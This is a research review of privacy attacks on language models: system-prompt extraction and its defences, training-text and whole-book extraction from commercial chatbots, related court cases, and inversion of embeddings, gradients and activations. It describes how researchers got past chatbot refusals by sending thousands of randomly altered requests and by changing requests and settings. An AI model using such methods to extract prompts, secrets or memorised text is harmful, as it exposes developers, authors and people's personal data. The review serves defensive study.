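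where each f is the estimated density at M. If M is ten times as common with the prompt as without it, Λ is 10. The provider treats a reply as safe only if Λ is below a threshold, set so that about 5% of leaking replies would pass by mistake.

If a reply fails the test, the provider generates a new one with a harmless dummy prompt, because an ordinary refusal would itself give information away. In one demonstration, the hidden prompt set a word limit, and the attacker had the model repeat sentences containing different guesses at that limit. A version of PromptKeeper that returned nothing when it detected a leak revealed the limit, because it returned nothing only for guesses near the true value.

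These are Jiang and colleagues' token F1 scores for extractions from Llama-3.1 8B, using the GPT Store prompts.

| Defence | Extraction requests | Ordinary questions with output2prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 |
| Instruction not to reveal | 55.6 | 31.5 |
| Filter on users' queries | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 |
| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 22.0 |

PromptKeeper reduced the success of both attacks to nearly the level expected if nothing leaked, and Jiang and colleagues found that replies still followed the system prompt well. Yang and colleagues got much worse results when they tested PromptKeeper with 50 other prompts and about 5,000 harmless questions tailored to those prompts.

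 Yang and colleagues had a language model rate both the leaks and the quality of the replies from 1 to 10.

| Defence on Llama-3.1 8B | Leak (lower is better) | Reply quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of defensive wording | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| SysVec | 1.1 | 4.4 |

On Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, PromptKeeper's leak scores were much better, at 2.6 and 2.5, but reply quality was only 4.0 and 4.5. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to false alarms on harmless replies to open-ended questions, whose probabilities vary more than the test assumes. The design also makes false alarms likely because a useful reply normally depends on the system prompt, and the test is designed to detect that dependence.

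PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with learned vectors, so the model has no text to repeat. These methods leak the least, but the vectors reproduce only part of a complex prompt's effect.

### Prompts that hold no secrets

The software security organisation OWASP rejects the premise of these defences. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends storing passwords and access keys in systems the model can't read and enforcing permissions with ordinary software. OWASP also argues that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application.

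Yang and colleagues' survey shows that some developers don't follow this advice. Roughly 17 of the leaking apps (about 1.6%) exposed access keys or similar secrets. One popular travel planner had its map service key in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. When the team reported leaks to Alibaba and Baidu, both companies classified them as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

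Removing credentials from a prompt doesn't protect its commercial value, since a competitor could still copy the app's instructions. Knowing those instructions may also help with other attacks. When Li and colleagues added extracted prompts to an attempt to hijack GPT-4o's behaviour, the success rate rose from 13% to as much as 77%. However, it also rose to 41% with output2prompt's reconstructions, which contained almost none of the key terms. The wording of the hijacking attempt also differed, so accurate knowledge of the prompt can explain only part of the increase.

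Some developers publish their prompts. xAI has released Grok's, and Willison (2024) reported in *26th August 2024* that Anthropic had begun publishing the prompts of its Claude chat apps and promised to keep them up to date. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* describes warnings that attackers could exploit the published text, but concludes that publication did not significantly increase the threat. Willison wrote that such prompts can give users documentation that the providers never thought to publish elsewhere.

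## Training text recovered from commercial chatbots

Unlike a system prompt, training text isn't part of a chatbot's input. Outsiders have difficulty extracting it from a commercial chatbot because the company has trained the model to hold a conversation instead of continuing a passage. The company also keeps the training data secret, so outsiders can't look up whether an output was in it.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) dealt with both difficulties and were the first to show on a large scale that a commercial chatbot can leak its training text.

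### Finding copies in billions of tokens

Nasr and colleagues started with nine open models whose training data anyone can search. They prompted each model with random five-token fragments of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. To set this threshold, they compared recent news articles with an older dataset, found no shared run longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that length to be safe.

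Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the generated tokens belonged to such copies. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from its training data. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues had confirmed only 604 memorised texts from GPT-2 with similar prompting. The counts aren't directly comparable, because one long passage contains many 50-token sequences, but Nasr and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks had recovered far more training text than anyone could verify by hand.

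For models with secret training data, the researchers merged four public datasets into a nine-terabyte collection of mostly web text and searched that instead. This search misses some copies. The researchers checked 494 ChatGPT outputs with a search engine and found 150 on the web, but only 70 of those were in the collection.

### ChatGPT in 2023

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT that the team attacked, at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing. When the team asked it to continue random fragments, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated were part of copied passages. The rate for OPT-1.3B, a small and much weaker open model, was 0.03%.

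Chat training had hidden the memorised text in two ways. A chat model begins a new reply after the user's message, so the user can't make it continue directly from the middle of a passage. It has also learned to decline some requests, or to answer a fragment with a helpful comment instead of continuing it.

The team then found an unusual kind of request that made the model drop its conversational style and generate text as a base model does. The model produced training text 150 times as often as it had under the failed attack just described, which implies that about 3% of its output was copied. The comparison doesn't show how often ordinary users received copied text, because both rates come from attacks.

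Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 different passages with $200 worth of queries. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000. The passages included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, code and the abstract of a research paper. Of 15,000 outputs checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

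The team used these passages to test how well chat training had hidden them. They gave the model the 1,000 longest, each without its last 50 tokens, as in the prefix test used on open models. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 3.5% of them exactly. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model with less chat training, completed 75%. An auditor who ran only this standard test on the chatbot would have missed nearly all the text it was known to reproduce.

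Estimates of how much more ChatGPT had memorised are much less certain. A statistical method that uses the number of repeats in a sample to predict how many items remain unseen gave a lower bound of 1.5 million 50-token sequences. The researchers thought the true number was more likely to be in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but that estimate assumes ChatGPT would behave like GPT-Neo 6B if someone sampled it for much longer.

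The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI worked with them to mitigate it. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

### Whole books from four chatbots

The 2023 attack returned arbitrary text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract particular books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

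They chose 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States, and mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised well. As a control, they added a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training.

In the first phase, the researchers gave a model part of the book's opening, usually from its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. They moved to the second phase only if an unbroken run of words in the reply matched at least 60% of the rest of the opening. Gemini and Grok complied directly. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked, up to a limit of 10,000. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue without giving it any more of the book.

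### Near-verbatim recall

The output often followed a book closely for thousands of words but with small changes, so the researchers needed a score that tolerated small differences without counting chance matches. Their score, near-verbatim recall, is

matched words in long passages / words in the whole book

A program first finds runs of words that appear in both texts in the same order. It joins neighbouring runs if at most two words separate them in either text, and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. In both rounds, the gap must be about the same length in the two texts.

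Suppose a book has 1,000 words and the output matches five runs of 60, 50, 40, 70 and 15 words. One changed word separates the first two runs, so the program joins them into a passage of 110 words. Eight changed words separate this passage from the run of 40, and the program joins them in the second round to make 150. The runs of 70 and 15 are too far from the others to be joined and too short to count alone. Near-verbatim recall is therefore 150/1,000, or 15%, although 235 words matched.

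The score therefore tends to understate extraction. It also doesn't count passages that come out in the wrong order or text that only imitates the book. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that all four models produced thousands of words that reused characters and plot elements without copying the wording.

### Results, safeguards and cost

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the second phase only.

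| Model | Altered requests | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are in the public domain. However, recall was 10% or less for most combinations of model and copyrighted book, and none of the models passed the first phase with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, or with the control.

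A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of the much longer *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700.

Safeguards took effect at different points. After the first phase succeeded, GPT-4.1 repeatedly refused to continue, typically at the end of the first chapter. Gemini's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and Claude refused some requests for more text. Ahmed and colleagues got past both by changing their requests and settings. Grok refused only once in the second phase, partway through *1984*.

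The companies could argue that nobody would extract a novel from a chatbot to avoid buying it. Extraction from Claude cost more than $100 per book, which made it an impractical way to pirate novels. Extraction from Gemini usually cost less than $1 per book, but the copies were less complete.

Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on September 9, 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since replaced all four models with newer ones, and no published study seems to have repeated the test on the successors.

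### Limits of testing a product

A long, nearly exact copy is strong evidence that the model memorised the passage, since chance can't plausibly explain thousands of matching words. Failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model didn't memorise it. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text from GPT-4.1 when they restarted it at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, so the refusals at the end of chapter one had hidden some of what it had memorised.

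Readers also can't use the table to rank the four models by how much they memorised. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model to extract as much as possible, and mostly report a single run. For Gemini, recall of the same book varied widely across nine combinations of two settings. A difference between two products could come from their training data, their chat training, their filters or the tester's choices, and an outsider can't separate these causes.

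Fine-tuning a commercial model through its maker's API can remove some of its safeguards, but the fine-tuned model is no longer the product the public uses. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books and tested them on 81 others. It reported that when the models were prompted with detailed plot summaries, their outputs covered up to 85–90% of a book's text.

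*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this figure is invalid. The study that produced it generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, or about 100 times as much text as the book. It counted any five-word match, far below the usual minimum of 50 tokens. The researchers removed phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but a detailed summary can still make a short phrase easy to guess. They also reported no results for control books.

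Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction. The study is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can make models reproduce memorised passages, but not that the models had memorised almost entire books. Cooper published the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the study in court.

### Extraction evidence in court

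AI companies say their models learn from copyrighted works but do not store copies of them. *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data* (Heikkilä, 2026) reports that extraction studies have put this defence in doubt. In the United States, the companies also rely on fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission.

Two US judges accepted the fair use defence in June 2025, in cases brought by authors, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both stressed that the authors had shown no outputs that infringed their works, according to Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025). Extracting one book from a model does little to show that the model can output another. Lemley and Cooper describe an attempt to generate *Sandman Slim*, one of the novels in the Meta case, from Llama 3.1 70B with the method that had reproduced *Harry Potter*. The model wrote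 a different story with some of the same characters.

Extraction mattered more in Germany, where the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a music rights society, in November 2025. It found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics and that its outputs also infringed copyright. OpenAI appealed. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that the same court ruled against Suno, a music generator, in July 2026 and ordered it to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that the model must contain copies of the songs because users can get the originals out of it.

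A British court had ruled the opposite way about an image generator in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, finding that the model was not itself an infringing copy. Lemley and Cooper note that US courts have not yet decided the question.

In the pending US cases, the companies argue that copying is rare or that users cause it. OpenAI told a court in September 2026 that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs reproduced text from the suing authors' books, typically a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026). In the news publishers' case, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At these rates, a billion conversations would contain at most about 700 such outputs in the authors' case and about 1,200 in the publishers'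 case.

These figures are compatible with the extraction studies because they are estimates of how often copied text appears in everyday use, while Ahmed and colleagues tested whether someone who tries hard can obtain it. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers also accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs and concealing tools that could search for their articles. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling in early November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

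In a case over the lyrics of 499 songs, Anthropic says that the person who prompts Claude is the one who infringes, that the music publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs, and that it has strengthened its safeguards, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The judge appeared open to the fair use defence at a daylong hearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained of getting no clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue.

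## Model size and text length across the published studies

Dong and colleagues' 2025 paper on activation attacks includes a table of the largest model and the longest text that researchers had attacked through each signal. One row covers text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector that an embedding model computes for a whole text so that a search system can find passages with similar meanings. Companies often store these vectors with outside database services that never receive the text.

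| Signal | Largest model (parameters) | Longest text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 110 million | 422 |
| Outputs | 7 billion | 256 |
| Gradients | 7 billion | 512 |
| Activations | 70 billion | 4,112 |

In the table, activation attacks work on models ten times as large and texts eight times as long as attacks on any other signal do, but this comparison has three weaknesses. The table includes only models of publicly known size, which leaves out most commercial chatbots. The gradient row covers training data, while the other rows cover text that someone gave to a trained model. The model size and text length in a row may also come from different experiments.

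### Checking the figures

Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token prompt from Llama-3-8B's activations. On Llama-3.3-70B, they used mental-health questions, all shorter than that prompt. With the same search settings, Token Basis Selection had a token F1 of 88 on the 70B model and 79 on the 8B model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's activations retain more information because they have 8,192 entries instead of 4,096, but the gap is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. Attacking the larger model took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory.

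The output row also combines two experiments. The 256-token limit comes from the system-prompt inverter that Zhang and colleagues trained on GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Their inverters for 7-billion-parameter models produced at most 64 tokens. The figure of 7 billion is too low, because they also applied the system-prompt inverter, without retraining, to Llama-3 70B, Qwen1.5-110B and Mixtral 8x22B, which has about 141 billion parameters. Token F1 was 53 on Qwen, while on Mixtral it was 75, about the same as on GPT-3.5.

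The gradient row cites TAG, GRAB and BiSR. The model size it lists, 7 billion parameters, matches the one in BiSR, which attacks split training and uses activations as well as gradients. The row leaves out DAGER, which had already recovered single texts from Llama-3 70B in 2024.

The model size in the embedding row is wrong by a factor of 100. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023), one of the four papers cited in the row, attacked embedding models with up to 11 billion parameters. The smallest model in its main test had 110 million. The table doesn't show which paper supplied the 422-token figure. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023), another of the four, used texts of at most 128 tokens.

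### Recovering text from a single vector

Morris and colleagues assume an attacker who has a stored vector *e* and can run the embedding model φ on any text. The attacker looks for

x̂ = arg max over x of cos(φ(x), e)

The vec2text method starts with a trained inverter that writes a first guess at the text from the target vector. The attacker embeds the guess and gives a second model the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors. The second model writes a better guess, and the process repeats.

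On 32-token Wikipedia passages, the attacker's first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 41% of the passages exactly, and keeping several candidate texts in each round instead of one raised this to 92%.

Accuracy falls as texts get longer. Morris and colleagues recovered 61% of web passages exactly from an OpenAI model's embeddings when the passages averaged 32 tokens, but 8% when they averaged 81. Longer texts offer more chances for an error, but that explains only part of the drop. If errors were independent and the accuracy per token had stayed the same, about 28% of the longer passages would have been recovered exactly.

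The size of the embedding model had no clear effect. Li, Xu and Song attacked four versions of Sentence-T5, using chat sentences of about 12 words. They recovered 18% of the sentences word for word from the version with 220 million parameters, 14% from the one with 770 million, and 17% from each of those with 3 billion and 11 billion.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on newer commercial models with texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47% of health-related instructions and 25% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalisation. They suggest that repetitive phrasing may have made the health-related instructions easier to recover.

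Elaasar and Lopes also attacked GTR-base, the embedding model used in the earlier 92% result, and recovered only 11% of general instructions. They allowed five rounds of correction, kept one candidate at a time, and trained on web passages instead of text similar to the test set. The same embedding model can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on how hard the attacker searches and the text used to train the attack.

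### The table updated to late 2026

In the next table, the size column gives the largest unmodified model of known size, and the length column gives the longest text. As in the older table, the two values in a row may come from different experiments. The table leaves out attacks that combine signals.

| Signal (target) | Largest model | Longest text | Batch | Attacker needs | Match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
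| Text embedding (stored text) | 11B | 128 tokens | 1 | The vector and use of the embedding model | 8% exact at an average of 81 tokens | Li, Xu and Song; Morris and colleagues |
| Next-token probabilities (user prompt) | 70B | 64 tokens | 1 | Probabilities and example prompts | 27% exact on 7B; token F1 of 53 on 70B | *Language Model Inversion* |
| Ordinary replies (user prompt) | 7B | 64 tokens | 1 | Replies and example prompts | 21% exact | Zhang and colleagues |
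| Ordinary replies (system prompt) | 141B | 433 tokens on average | 1 | Replies and example prompts | Partial; token F1 of 62 at 433 tokens | Zhang and colleagues |
| Replies to requests for the prompt (system prompt) | 671B | Over 4,000 tokens | 1 | Ability to send messages | Partial; often a paraphrase | Zheng and colleagues; Li, Lin and colleagues |
| Weight gradient (training batch) | 70B | 512 tokens | Up to 128 | The gradient and the weights | Nearly exact if the batch has fewer than *d* tokens | *DAGER*; Li and Li |
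| Activations of all tokens (user prompt) | 70B | 4,112 tokens | 1 | Activations, plus the weights or example texts | Token F1 of 87 at 4,112 tokens | Dong and colleagues |
| Generated text (memorised training text) | 72B | A 304-page novel | None | Ability to prompt the model, often with a passage's opening | Nearly exact for some books | Cooper and colleagues |

Mixtral 8x22B has 141 billion parameters and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

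Readers can't use the table to rank signals by how much they leak. Zhou and colleagues point out that attacks with similar goals can have different practical implications because they assume different access and prior knowledge. An attacker with activations and weights has far more information than a customer who sees only a reply. The kind of match also differs from row to row.

Models larger than the largest one tested may also be vulnerable. White-box attacks on a 70-billion-parameter model need expensive hardware, so researchers' budgets may explain why nobody has published a result for a larger one. The table doesn't show whether an attack would work at a row's maximum model size and maximum text length together. For example, no experiment in it recovered a 4,112-token prompt from the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model.

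### What sets the limits

**Outputs.** An inverter's maximum output length limits how much text it can recover, and its outputs tend to be about as long as the texts it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained an inverter on system prompts of about 200 tokens, then tested it on prompts of different lengths.

| Average original prompt | Average reconstruction | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 tokens | 173 tokens | 67.8 |
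| 192 tokens | 182 tokens | 74.5 |
| 277 tokens | 191 tokens | 70.0 |
| 433 tokens | 204 tokens | 61.8 |

The inverter added text to short prompts and condensed long ones. For a 433-token prompt, a 204-token output would have missed more than half of the text even if every token were correct. Training on longer prompts would raise the share that the inverter could recover, but the attacker would need a supply of them.

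The target's size seems to matter less than whether the inverter was trained on that target. When *Language Model Inversion* tested its inverter for Llama-2 7B Chat on the larger chat models, token F1 fell from 76 to 44 on the 13B version and 43 on the 70B version. The much larger increase from 13B to 70B made almost no difference, so most of the loss probably came from switching to a model the inverter wasn't trained on.

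The span test on gradients works only when the batch has fewer tokens than the model's width *d*. With 512 tokens per text, the batch can hold one text for GPT-2 (width 768), seven for Llama-3-8B (4,096) and 15 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (8,192). A wider model can therefore leak more text from a single gradient. LoRA lowers the token limit from *d* to the rank of its small matrices.

The number of texts in a batch is, alone, a poor measure of how much an attack can recover. Meerza and colleagues list the largest batch for seven gradient attacks: one text for DLG and TAG, four for LAMP, eight for BGP (an attack on encoder models), and 128 for FILM, DAGER and their own FedSpy-LLM. These are the sizes researchers tried, whether or not the attack recovered any text. On GPT-2, for example, DAGER recovered nothing from batches of 128 film-review sentences.

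The same list gives DAGER's computation on text-generating models as proportional to the batch size and the text length. *DAGER* reports that the computation grows with the cube of both. Doubling the batch size would double the computation under the first formula but multiply it by eight under the second, which matters when judging whether a large attack is practical.

Li and Li tested SOMP on models up to Qwen3-8B. It can go beyond the full-rank limit, but its search for candidate texts gets harder as the texts get longer.

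**Activations.** The attacker receives a separate vector for every token, so a longer text adds evidence as well as unknowns. Length therefore slows recovery more than it reduces accuracy, at least when the attacker has the model's weights. However, the 4,112-token prompt scored below its dataset's average.

Learned inverters for activations, like those for outputs, do worse on prompts that are longer and less like their training examples. They can still work on a large model. Dong and colleagues trained an inverter on texts of up to 512 tokens, and on the 70-billion-parameter model it reached a token F1 of 91 on long mental-health questions and 60 on programming prompts.

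**Text embeddings.** The vector stays the same size however long the text is, and recovery gets worse as texts get longer. Embedding models learn to place similar texts close together, so the details that separate two long texts may change the vector very little. Storage capacity alone doesn't explain the decline, since the OpenAI model that Morris and colleagues attacked returns 1,536 numbers, which hold 24,576 bits at 16 bits each, while 128 tokens from a vocabulary of about 100,000 need at most 2,176 bits. Li, Xu and Song argue that averaging over tokens makes exact inversion impossible in general, but the 92% result shows that this is seldom an obstacle for short texts.

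Extraction can recover a whole novel if the model has memorised it, but no amount of searching will recover a paragraph that left no usable trace in the weights. Larger models tend to memorise more. On commercial products, refusals and filters also limit what can be extracted.

### One text seen through each signal

Suppose a client trains a model of width 4,096 on a batch of four texts of 2,000 tokens each, and the attacker wants to recover one of the texts.

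The batch contains 8,000 tokens, nearly twice the model's width of 4,096, so every token in the vocabulary passes the span test on the full gradient. Two such texts would total 4,000 tokens, and the test would work in exact arithmetic. But only 96 directions would remain uncovered, so a random vector would typically lie just 15% of its length away from the span (√(96/4,096) ≈ 0.15), and a little noise could hide that gap. All four texts would fit on a model of width 8,192, with the same narrow margin.

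Whether the long text is exposed therefore depends on the length of the other texts in the batch. If they had 300 tokens each, the batch would total 2,900 tokens, and the long text would be exposed on the original model too. SOMP might still recover something from the full batch, but its tests used texts a quarter as long.

In split training, the server would receive 2,000 activation vectors for the chosen text, and the other three texts would not interfere. Recovering all 2,000 tokens would take about 30 hours at the speed SipIt reached on short prompts with Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes the attacker has the client's current weights, which change during training.

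Now suppose a user submits the same 2,000-token text to the finished model as a prompt. The next-token probabilities could hold up to 65,536 bits, almost twice the 34,000 that the text needs at 17 bits per token. In principle they could identify the text, but an inverter limited to 64 tokens would return only 3% of its length. An inverter that works from the model's replies and writes about 200 tokens would return about 10%. If a company stored the text as a single embedding, the longest version of vec2text would return 128 tokens, or about 6%.

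An attacker who sees none of these signals has to wait until training is over and then try to extract the text from the model. Batch size no longer matters at that point. The attacker might get all 2,000 tokens of a popular passage from its opening words if the training data contained many copies, but the model may not have memorised any of a private document that appeared once.
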